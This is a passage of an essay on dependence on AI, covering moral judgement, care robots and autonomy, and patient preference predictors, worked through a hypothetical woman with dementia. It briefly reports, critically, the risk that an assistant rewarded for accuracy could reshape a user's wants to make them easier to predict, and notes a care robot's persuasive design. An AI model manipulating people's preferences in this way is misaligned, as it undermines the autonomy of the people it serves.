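Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues let whoever applies the idea of governable dependence decide which abilities people need. The hardest question is whether people need to use their own moral judgement, and the answer depends on the views already in dispute. Mill would say that everyone does. Bentham's Bulldog might say that people could safely let that judgement decline in large public matters once machines judged better. The idea is most useful where people already agree on which abilities to preserve and want to know whether they are preserving them.

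Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving people a job of their own rather than having them mainly correct an AI. People whose main job is to correct an AI tend to stop paying attention and get less practice. In one study, consultants solved problems 23% less well when an AI wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish-style arrangement for breast screening, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system could each read every scan separately, and either could send a patient for more tests. In a study, this approach detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists did. Ruth could do something similar by writing down what she thinks about the quarrel before she asks the assistant.

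### The study that would settle it

To learn whether AI weakens moral judgement, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different kinds of assistant, let them use these for a long time, and then take them away. One group's assistant might answer personal questions directly. A second group's might first ask what they think, as Lara and Deckers propose. A third group would agree not to ask AI about personal matters, though it might be hard to find enough people willing to do that for a year. Comparing the first two groups would still be useful without the third.

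After a year, everyone would go without the assistant for a month or two. Researchers would test them before the study began, on the first day without the assistant, and at the end of the break. A difference that appeared on the first day but was gone by the end would suggest that people were out of practice, while one that remained would be more serious.

Parts of this study have already been done. Liu's trials used random assignment but tested only brief AI help. *Epistemic Transfer* describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people got worse at judging new items alone, but it had no comparison group without AI. *Who's in Charge?* mentions two randomised trials of sustained use, which found no clear lasting benefit to well-being but did not test judgement. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* follows doctors forward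 in time and measures how often they find polyps of at least 5 millimetres, but moral judgement has no comparable outcome to count.

Researchers could still test some of the abilities that Hills describes without deciding who is right about ethics. They could ask people to explain a verdict in their own words, apply the same reason to an unfamiliar case, and say what would change their minds. They could also plant a piece of bad advice and see who notices. To look for changed values, they could have people list what they care about at the start of the study and show them the list at the end. People might say they had learned something, or be surprised by how much their values had changed. Friends could also say whether a decision sounded like the person they knew, although friends are sometimes slow to accept a change for the better.

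The people who depended most on their assistants would be the most likely to drop out of a study that took the assistants away, which would make the harm look smaller than it was. Researchers would have to keep tracking these people after they left. Researchers also couldn't ethically take away help that someone needed to stay safe, so they would withdraw only the personal advice.

If people who had received direct answers still judged worse two months later, that would strongly support Mill's comparison with muscles. If they judged just as well, his followers could still say that using judgement is worthwhile in itself, which a trial cannot test. Neither result would apply easily to Ruth. Her memory will get worse with or without an assistant, so researchers would have to compare her with other people who have the same illness, some of whom might never be able to manage without help again.

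## Do machine carers leave dependent people in charge of their lives?

Ruth will need more help as her illness gets worse, whether people or machines provide it. For someone in her position, still running her own life with that help matters more than being able to manage alone. She controls her daily life to the extent that she decides things like when to get up, who comes into her flat and where she lives, and that people and machines act on her decisions.

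Researchers have run randomised trials of care robots for over a decade, mostly measuring whether people became calmer or less lonely, and sometimes whether staff found the work easier. These outcomes matter, but they don't measure how much control people have over their lives. A care-home resident who stops asking to go out may be more content or may have given up, and the staff's work becomes easier in both cases.

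### A seal that comes and goes

Paro is a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it or talk to it. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes received Paro, some received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest carried on as usual. In the homes with seals, a research assistant handed one to each participant on three afternoons a week for ten weeks and collected it after 15 minutes.

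Residents given the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than those given the switched-off one. Videos also showed slightly more pleasure and less agitation than under usual care, but staff ratings of agitation did not differ between the groups. The working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood and agitation. The assistants asked for each resident's agreement before every session, so residents could refuse the seal, but they could not ask for it on a Sunday. The trial did not measure whether residents had any more say over the rest of the week.

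A more recent Japanese trial left residents freer to use Paro as they liked. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), staff in six group homes put the seal on a table in the common room for an hour, announced it, and left residents to play with it or not. For a month, some homes did this once a week and others three times a week. Among the 85 residents analysed, symptoms such as agitation and apathy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But staff who put out the seal more often reported a larger fall in the burden of caring, by about 3 points on a 60-point scale.

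That result is uncertain because the staff who filled in the questionnaires knew how often the seal had been brought in, the pandemic ended the trial early, and there was no comparison group without Paro. Even if the result is right, the clearest benefit went to the staff. When the hour was up, they announced that it was time to put Paro away, whether or not anyone was still holding it.

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of Paro and other care robots, with 2,476 participants, some of them children. They looked at seven kinds of outcome and found a statistically significant average benefit for only one, neuropsychiatric symptoms such as anxiety and delusions. The benefit was 0.44 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.84. That estimate came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it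 no longer statistically significant. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a moderate worsening to a large improvement.

Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes did not include control over daily life, and only two of the 34 trials took place in people's homes or communities. The closest outcome was quality of life, for which they found no clear gain. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, which covers people with dementia, found significant improvements in quality of life in two of seven robot studies, while one trial recorded a decline in its Paro group. Quality of life can also rise without any gain in control, as when a doctor treats the pain of someone whose relatives make every decision for her.

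### ElliQ and who sets the goals

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who live alone. It starts conversations on its own, suggests activities, reminds users about their medicines and offers to call their family. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes how firefighters brought one to Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old living alone on a remote part of the Washington coast. Where to live is one of the largest decisions left to a person in Worrell's position, and a device that helped her stay at home would protect that choice, even if some of its reminders annoyed her.

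*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, August 2026) analyses the code of ethics that ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, wrote for its products. The preprint comes from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and two of its seven authors work for Intuition Robotics. Under the code, if Ruth's daughter wanted her to take a daily walk, ElliQ would suggest it to Ruth and promote it only if she agreed. Health professionals whom Ruth had connected to the robot could set some goals themselves, such as taking a medicine. ElliQ also limits how often it starts conversations each day, and it cannot manage its user's money even if she asks.

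These rules are sensible, but they describe what the company intends, not how its customers fare. They also leave some room for pressure. The company writes that the user's wishes should govern ElliQ's unprompted recommendations "when possible", and that the robot's power to "drive human behavior change" should serve the user's wellbeing. If Ruth would rather have cake than a walk, somebody has to decide what counts as wellbeing. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) warns that designers who make robots humanlike so that people will trust and obey them may violate those people's autonomy. ElliQ has no face and reminds its users that it is a robot, which probably lessens this risk, but its friendly manner still helps it persuade them.

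The best-known figures on ElliQ come from *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the company's chief executive. In a survey of 173 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, 80% said they felt less lonely with it, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. The survey had no comparison group, and the 105 people who didn't answer it had used the robot less. ElliQ also asked the questions itself, and users may find it awkward to tell a companion that it hasn't helped. New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, but that figure also covers only people who had the robot.

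Some of the complaints were about control, though none of the survey's headline figures were. ElliQ prompts its user several times a day to talk or do something, which surprised or annoyed some people. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such prompts intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence.

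Privacy also affects control because people may behave differently at home if they think someone is checking on them. The company says in its code that it shares data only with "explicit and specific permission". Broadbent and colleagues write that users had agreed to data sharing through the privacy policy and terms of service, which seems much less specific. They also describe a weekly report on a user's activity that she can pass to her doctor. If Ruth chose to share it each week, it could save her a trip to the surgery. If her daughter had switched it on and Ruth had forgotten, the doctor would be receiving reports without Ruth's knowledge.

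For *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*, Kang, Kim and Pelish interviewed nine people who had received the robot free from a local office for ageing. They found that it relieved loneliness but did not improve physical health. Two of the nine had sent it back, partly because they felt it invaded their privacy. Nine interviews can't show how common such worries are, but those two people were able to return the device, a form of control that a care-home resident may not have over a sensor in the ceiling.

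A randomised trial comparing ElliQ users with people on a waiting list has been on the public register for some years. According to Baycrest's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults*, it aims to promote independence as well as reduce loneliness. But its research questions cover loneliness, the use of technology, well-being and the experience of carers, so even a good result would not show whether users had more say in their lives.

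### Pepper and the unrequested pill

*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a Pepper robot. Pepper is a humanoid robot with expressive gestures, and the team had trained Sava for conversation and emotional support. The team is interested in people with *mild cognitive impairment*, whose thinking has declined more than is usual for their age. Nearly everyone they interviewed thought such a robot could be valuable company for lonely people, but many worried that it would talk down to them.

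The pilot was small, and the team had not yet published its full results. The pilot recorded people's impressions of a robot rather than changes in their lives. The worry about tone still matters for control, because a carer who talks to Ruth as if she were a child may soon stop asking what she wants.

Respess and colleagues also want robots to follow moral rules when commands conflict, such as when to dispense medication that a patient hasn't asked for. If Ruth hasn't asked for a pill, she may have forgotten it, and offering it would help her do what she meant to do. But she may also be skipping it because it makes her dizzy. A robot that couldn't tell the difference would sometimes overrule her while appearing to help, and a pilot about conversation can't show how often that would happen.

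### Restraint and falls in Japanese nursing homes

The evidence that bears most closely on residents' control over their lives comes from Japanese nursing homes. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) used data on which robots each home had and which tasks the robots performed. Homes that adopted robots used less physical restraint, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers. These homes also employed more people and kept them longer, and both differences were larger for care workers on non-regular contracts and in homes that adopted monitoring robots. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch.

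Being tied down takes away almost all of a resident's control, so a reduction in restraint matters more here than a better mood score. Robots could plausibly cause such a reduction, because staff have less reason to restrain a resident in bed at night if a sensor alerts them when she gets up. But well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to avoid restraint, in which case the robots need not have caused the improvement.

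The same team, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, dealt with this problem for staffing in an earlier paper, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*. They used local differences in robot subsidies, which made some homes more likely to buy robots for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. They concluded that robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the economists took as a sign that the work had become lighter.

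These staffing changes could help residents or harm them. If care workers stay longer, they have time to learn how each person likes to be washed. But in *Using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, Lee told Engineers Ireland that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones. A resident who has to explain her preferences to someone new every week may give up and accept whatever care she gets.

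A resident who isn't tied down may still not be free to go where she likes, because a nurse may steer her back to bed whenever she stands up. Boddington's hospital observations suggest how easily this could happen.

Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, which help residents with physical activities. The robots may have been unsafe, or residents who had spent their days in a chair may have started moving about and sometimes fallen. Sorell and Draper would let a resident who can weigh that risk take it, but a count of falls doesn't show whether the residents who fell had chosen to take it.

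One very small study, *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022), did look at where residents went. It followed three nursing-home residents with severe care needs for two weeks before staff began using a robot that helps people get up, and for four weeks afterwards. With the robot, the residents visited more places in and around the home. This widened their lives, but with only three people and no comparison group, the staff's extra attention may have contributed as much as the robot. It would also help to know who chose the places.

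### How the same help can free or confine

Some dependent people would gladly have fewer human helpers around. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven participants expected that a robot would let them do things when they wanted, without waiting for a helper. One said that having assistants in the house felt like being at "work" because of the obligation to be pleasant to them. Arguments for human care usually stress the benefits of company and seldom mention this obligation. A machine could let someone who needs help in the bathroom every morning wash without a stranger in the room.

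In *Health Care Professionals' Experiences Regarding Facilitators of and Barriers to Sustained Use*, staff who worked with a small robot called Ivy said that its reminders to get up, shower and take medicine also gave people with intellectual disabilities more control over their routines. One man was proud that staff no longer had to come in with him. These are the staff's impressions, and the clients might have described the effect differently, but the man's pride suggests that he felt he had gained something.

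Machines for intimate care can also restrict the people they care for. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) quotes a carer in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, who had tried a robot that dealt with residents' urine and faeces. The robot spared residents from being touched by a stranger, but they had to lie still in a fixed position while it rubbed against their skin. The staff eventually took the job back.

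Whether dependent people stay in charge of their lives often depends less on the machine than on who controls its settings. Suppose Ruth has a sensor under her mattress. If it alerts her daughter only when Ruth has been out of bed for half an hour at night, it may allow Ruth to keep living alone. If it reports every trip to the kitchen, her daughter will start asking about them, and Ruth may stay in bed to avoid the questions. Li discusses a harder case, in which a robot stops someone from leaving a building. This would imprison a person who can still judge the danger, though it may protect someone who no longer can.

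Care workers disagree about whether staff or residents should have final control over care robots. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* found two studies in which staff wanted that control themselves, mainly for safety. In other studies, staff were more concerned about residents' autonomy and dignity, and several suggested an emergency shut-off button. A button would help only if residents could reach it and staff respected its use.

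### Compared with whom?

Whether a robot leaves Ruth with more control depends on what care she would otherwise get. A patient human carer who came every day would probably do better than any machine now available, but many people will never be offered such a carer. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* reports that American nursing homes lost over 14% of their workers after February 2020 and had to limit admissions, which left some older people without care.

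Suppose that over a fortnight Ruth cares about 20 decisions, such as when to eat, whether to see a neighbour and what to wear to church. The table gives invented results for four arrangements to show how much the comparison matters.

| Arrangement | Ruth decides and it happens | Someone else decides | Ruth decides but nobody can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home without help | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| At home with an assistant | 14 | 3 | 3 |
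| At home with a good daily carer | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| In a short-staffed care home | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The assistant gives Ruth more control than she would have alone or in the care home, and less than she would have with the carer. When she has no help (first row), someone else makes only one of the 20 decisions, but ten of the 19 she makes herself are never carried out. A researcher who counted only interference would wrongly conclude that she had the most control in this case.

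*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in that half. In interviews, participants spoke of getting their routines back and of *self-efficacy*, the belief that one can manage. Self-efficacy is closer than loneliness to a measure of control over one's life, but a person can believe she is managing while other people make her decisions.

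The places with the worst alternatives to robots may also find robots hardest to use. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* found that a robot in Canadian facilities could save staff work, but that short-staffed teams struggled to find time to maintain it. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* reported that about half of the Japanese facilities that had introduced robotic equipment seemed not to use it effectively. The same researchers had earlier found that staff talked to residents more after long-term use of machines that help lift and move people. So a care home probably needs enough staff before robots can free them to spend more time with residents.

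### A trial of control

Berlinger and colleagues note that nobody yet has long-term data on older people's use of AI tools, so researchers don't know whether people who live with such machines for years keep up their own projects or still have a say in large decisions, such as selling the house. Newer trials in people's homes have not begun to answer these questions. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, randomly assigned 73 people living alone in and around Tokyo to have a small talking robot for four weeks or to go without. They measured loneliness, well-being, depression and how often people laughed.

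Control would not be especially hard to measure. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, a British questionnaire, already asks people how much control they have over their daily lives. But people get used to having little say and may then report that they have enough. So researchers should also ask each participant at the start to name a few things she wants to keep doing and a few decisions she wants to keep making. For Ruth these might be singing in the choir, choosing her own clothes, and deciding whether her sister visits.

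The trial could recruit several hundred people who live alone and have begun to need help, and follow them for at least three years. One group would have an assistant whose settings they controlled themselves, with someone to help if needed. A second would have the same assistant with settings chosen by relatives or staff. A third would receive extra hours from a human carer at the same cost, and a fourth would keep the help they already had. Every six months, an interviewer who didn't know which group each participant was in would ask which projects the participant was still pursuing and which of their decisions still stood. If someone had stopped singing, for example, the interviewer would find out whether she had lost interest, become too ill, or never been offered a lift. Researchers could use the assistant's logs to count how often it repeated a suggestion after someone had refused it.

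Researchers would have to keep following people who moved into care homes. If the assistant worked, some very frail participants who would otherwise have moved would still be living at home, and they might have less control over their lives than the healthier people still at home in the other groups. Comparing only those at home could then make a useful assistant look harmful.

The machines would also change during the trial. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ's software is updated every three or four weeks, which would mean about 40 to 50 versions in three years. Researchers could not learn much about any one version before it was replaced, but a trial designed like this could still show whether it matters that the person being cared for controls the settings.

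## Can anyone else keep a person's values accurately?

Ruth may one day be unable to say whether her assistant is following the settings she chose. Someone else will then have to judge what she wants from memory, her letters or a machine's prediction. They could get her values wrong, or they could accurately describe what she valued at 78 when, at 82, she has come to care about other things. Better prediction would make the first kind of mistake rarer, but it could not settle whether to follow her earlier values or her current ones.

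### How often relatives guess right

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to relatives, who act as *surrogates*. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would choose 68% of the time.

The patients in these studies could still speak for themselves. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains that researchers used imaginary situations because nobody can check a guess against the wishes of someone in a coma. In one, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The patient said whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped,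 and the surrogate separately guessed her answer. The 68% is the share of guesses that matched. Over 90% of the 151 scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or prolong life, so a daughter who did badly on them might still know her mother's other wishes, such as which hymns she wants at her funeral.

Surrogates may do worse at a real bedside, where they are grieving and have to take in medical facts quickly. The review found that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and that discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. Other evidence on discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which surrogates who had talked with the patient were considerably more accurate, and another in which surrogates improved after hearing the patient discuss her values. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which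 talking only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, so some families may become more confident without knowing any more.

### What a high score can hide

A later study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how a surrogate can score well while knowing little about the patient. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

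Statisticians allow for this with a measure called *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance in about 95.1% of cases (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). They actually agreed in 96%, which is barely higher and gives a kappa of 0.18.

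Shalowitz and colleagues used American opinion surveys to write a crude rule for predicting patients' choices. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so people who had known the patient for decades did no better than a rule that used no information about the individual. These scenarios were probably easier than usual, which would explain why both scores were above the surrogates' average of 68%.

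Ruth mainly needs a surrogate who knows how her wishes differ from other people's. If most women her age would accept two weeks in hospital but she would rather risk dying at home, a surrogate who guesses the common answer will fail her, even if the surrogate's guesses are accurate on average.

### From averages to digital twins

A *preference predictor* is a model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. The simplest kind looks up how similar people answered. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working example, which researchers built from the answers of 1,811 Swiss people in a large survey of ageing. One version used demographic facts, a second used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. The researchers trained each version on four-fifths of the people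 and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone.

The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all three versions were more accurate than the respondents' own partners. This is a real advantage over relatives, but only on one yes-or-no question. How much it shows about predicting individual wishes depends on how evenly the respondents were split. If 65% of them had wanted resuscitation, for example, a machine that always said yes would have been right 65% of the time.

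Others want a predictor that starts from the patient's own words. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal for a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. Developers would further train an existing language model on one person's emails, medical records, questionnaires or interviews. Doctors could then describe the medical situation and ask the model what that person would want. Earp and colleagues have not finished a prototype, but they point to a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used interviews with 1,052 people to simulate each of them. The simulations predicted people's answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

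Earp and colleagues say that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, which is the share they got right. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, a simulation that scored 85% on this measure would match them on 68% of questions. A fair comparison would have to adjust the surrogates' score too, since their patients would also sometimes have changed their answers.

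Other tests suggest that language models predict the average person better than the individual. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may well do better, but *Item-Mean Surrogates* (August 2026) still found that models standing in for survey respondents lacked accuracy about specific people. A person's own earlier answers contained information that the models failed to recover from descriptions of her.

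Simple methods can use such answers surprisingly well. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Language models hardly improved with these examples, but a small neural network fitted separately to each person predicted 82% of that person's further decisions, or 76% when people could also be undecided. Explanations may add less than one would hope. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), language models given people's reasons for their choices did no better than a linear model, which gives each factor, such as the years of life gained, a fixed weight and adds up the results.

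An hour of answering hard questions while Ruth is well might therefore be a better basis for predicting her treatment choices than a chatbot's impression of her letters. Kidney dilemmas all have the same form, so 20 answers are good evidence about the twenty-first, but no set of earlier cases resembles Ruth's quarrel with her only sister.

No one can fully check a predictor on the patients who need it. Some die without regaining the ability to say whether it was right. Those who recover may have been changed by the experience, so their approval doesn't prove that the prediction was right at the time. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what these people say shortly before and, if possible, after. They accept that this leaves some doubt, but point out that nobody can check a relative's judgement any better.

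### Reading the letters or predicting from them

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails however much the patient has written. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living paralysed and brain-damaged on a machine, her family can read the message and don't need a predictor. The predictor would only hide when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the predictor will still produce an answer from patterns in other people's writing, and her family may mistake it for knowledge of Alice.

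The evidence is more likely to conflict. Perhaps Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbade withdrawing life support, and often defended that rule in writing. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared they would judge her. Marchegiani expects a model that learned from all these messages to favour the view Alice expressed most often.

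Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds what the patient wrote for and against a treatment and shows each passage with its date and source. Relatives and doctors would weigh the passages themselves. She admits that this could expose secrets, such as an affair, that a prediction might reveal only indirectly.

Marchegiani's argument is convincing for direct statements, but much of the relevant evidence Ruth's daughter has about her mother is indirect. Ruth may never have mentioned ventilators, but she wrote angrily about her own mother's last month on a ward, turned down a knee operation, and left hospital early after a fall. Together these facts make it more likely that she would refuse a ventilator, though they don't settle the question. A search for "life support" might miss the knee operation. Marchegiani would presumably want the family to weigh this evidence,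 which seems right if the patient has relatives with time to do it. But some patients have no relatives, and relatives are often wrong.

Designers can also combine prediction with search. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that points to a 1990 email. In it, a man who had seen a friend's father unable to speak wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The email might not be what produced the prediction, because the reasons a model gives can differ from how it reached its answer, but the family could read the email and judge for themselves.

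A different risk is that an assistant that has advised Ruth for years could change what she wants. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares predictors to the systems that recommend videos. If developers reward such a system only for accuracy, it can succeed by reporting what people want or by making their wants easier to predict. If the assistant often reminded Ruth that she hates hospitals, she might come to say so more firmly, and its predictions would improve because it had changed her. This risk is much smaller with a predictor built from old letters and consulted only when she is unconscious.

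### Whether a correct prediction respects anyone

In Marchegiani's summary, Annoni, another critic, argues that autonomy includes taking part in a decision. On this view, even a predictor that was never wrong would not be enough, because the patient has to express her preference through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. Similarly, Ruth has not voted if a neighbour fills in her ballot, even if the neighbour correctly guesses her choice.

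Earp and colleagues answer that a personalised predictor draws on the patient's own words and behaviour, which connects it to her authentic values. Its prediction is therefore about Ruth rather than about women of her age, but it still isn't her decision. Her daughter's guess isn't her decision either, and nobody thinks doctors should ignore that. Annoni's objection is a good reason to treat any prediction as evidence about Ruth, without the authority of her own decision. In practice, Earp and colleagues want much the same, since they would leave relatives and doctors responsible for the choice.

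Two more critics, Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, think that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps a family to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they never learn why. This is fair as long as he is in the situation he had in mind. If doctors develop a treatment he had never heard of, his family will need his reasons to work out whether his refusal covers it.

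An advance directive avoids Annoni's objection because the patient writes it herself. But the US President's Council on Bioethics noted that few Americans had one and that many directives were vague. Doctors may not follow a patient's wishes even when she has stated them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made care more likely to match patients' goals.

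One of the best uses for a predictor may therefore be to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. Ballantyne and Style suggest this in a comment that Earp and colleagues welcome. Ruth might read in the draft that she would refuse a feeding tube, and cross it out. Whatever she left in would be her own instruction, and each correction would show her family where the predictor was wrong about her.

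Relatives seem willing to use predictors but not to be bound by them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea, though a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use one because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what she would have chosen, so accuracy scores like the 68% don't measure how well they did.

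Earp and colleagues don't want a predictor simply to match choices either. A critic named Schwan asked whether it should estimate what a patient would choose or what best fits her values, and they prefer her values. For example, they think a patient who would refuse a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles should still get the medicine.

That seems humane, but it changes what counts as accurate. The surrogate studies and the Swiss predictor measured accuracy by agreement with what people said they would choose. If designers want a predictor to override some of those choices, a mismatch could be an error or the result they intended, so they need another way to tell which of a person's attitudes are truly hers. Ruth's dread of hospitals might be like the fear of needles, or it might be a considered view about how she wants to die.

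### Margo's two sets of wishes

The best-known case about changing wishes is that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited and described. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts that she leafed through mystery novels, painted the same picture every day in art class, and struck Firlik as carefree and always cheerful. As Bae explains, Ronald Dworkin then imagined that, before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing everything except comfort care if she developed dementia, partly because she thought life without self-awareness was not worthwhile. In his version, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

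Dworkin would follow the directive, partly because he thought such patients were no longer autonomous. He also distinguished *experiential interests*, such as comfort and enjoyment, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo still enjoys her days, but Dworkin thought someone in her condition could no longer form a view of her whole life. Her only critical interests are therefore the ones she formed earlier, and treating her would go against them.

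It is hard to accept that doctors should let a cheerful woman die of a curable infection. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks they should attend to the patient as she is now. Someone who signs a directive may have little idea what dementia will be like, and can't reconsider once it has advanced. On this view, Margo's present wish for her paints and books should guide her care.

*Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes one of the stronger versions of the present-interests view, on which it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. If that were right, it would be hard to explain why it would be wrong for Margo's relatives to post funny videos of her confusion if she never found out. Most people would think the relatives had wronged her, which suggests that at least some of her earlier values still count.

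Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. On her account, a person can value something without having a view of her life as a whole, but valuing is more than wanting. Someone who wants a cake won't mind if the craving passes, but someone who values her friendships would think it a loss to stop caring about them, and may feel ashamed when she treats a friend badly. A man with dementia might badly want a new truck and fail to see that buying it would use up the money he hopes to leave his grandchildren. Those who help him should protect what he values, even if that means talking him out of the truck.

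So for Jaworska, the decision about Margo would depend on what painting means to Margo. If it is only a pleasant pastime, Dworkin's argument keeps much of its force. If she is proud of the pictures and upset when she can't finish one, she still has values of her own, and her old directive should not simply override them. Someone would have to spend time with her to find out, and even then might not be sure.

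### A perfect predictor and three Ruths

Suppose Ruth is 82 and has advanced dementia, and her assistant can perfectly predict what she would say at any stage of her life. It can also describe the person she once hoped to become, someone braver and quicker to forgive. Her daughter asks it three questions.

| Question | Ruth at 78 | Ruth at 82 | The Ruth she hoped to become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should she go into hospital with pneumonia? | No, keep me at home | Yes, the nurses are kind | Yes, there is no need to be afraid |
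| Should her sister visit? | Not until she says sorry | Yes, every day | Yes, and I should say sorry first |
| Should anyone tell her that an old friend has died? | Yes, never lie to me | No, she wants only good news | Yes, so that I can write to his widow |

The assistant has made no mistake in the table, but the daughter still doesn't know whether to call an ambulance. Dworkin would have her follow Ruth as she was at 78, while Dresser would have her follow Ruth at 82. Jaworska would want to know whether Ruth values the nurses' company or merely likes it. The daughter can't find out which philosopher is right by collecting more data about Ruth, because they disagree about which facts about her matter.

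If Ruth were unconscious, the choice would be easier, since she would have no present wishes to set against her earlier ones. Prediction is most useful in such cases, and most of the surrogate studies were about them. Dementia is harder because the patient is often awake and still has wishes.

### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds a similar difficulty in advising people who are well. Lang thinks an AI moral adviser that adapts to each user would need two models, one of the user as she is now and one of her *aspirational self*, the person she wishes to be. The adviser's job is to help her become more like that person. But her idea of who she wishes to be may be vague, romantic or contradictory, and it changes over time.

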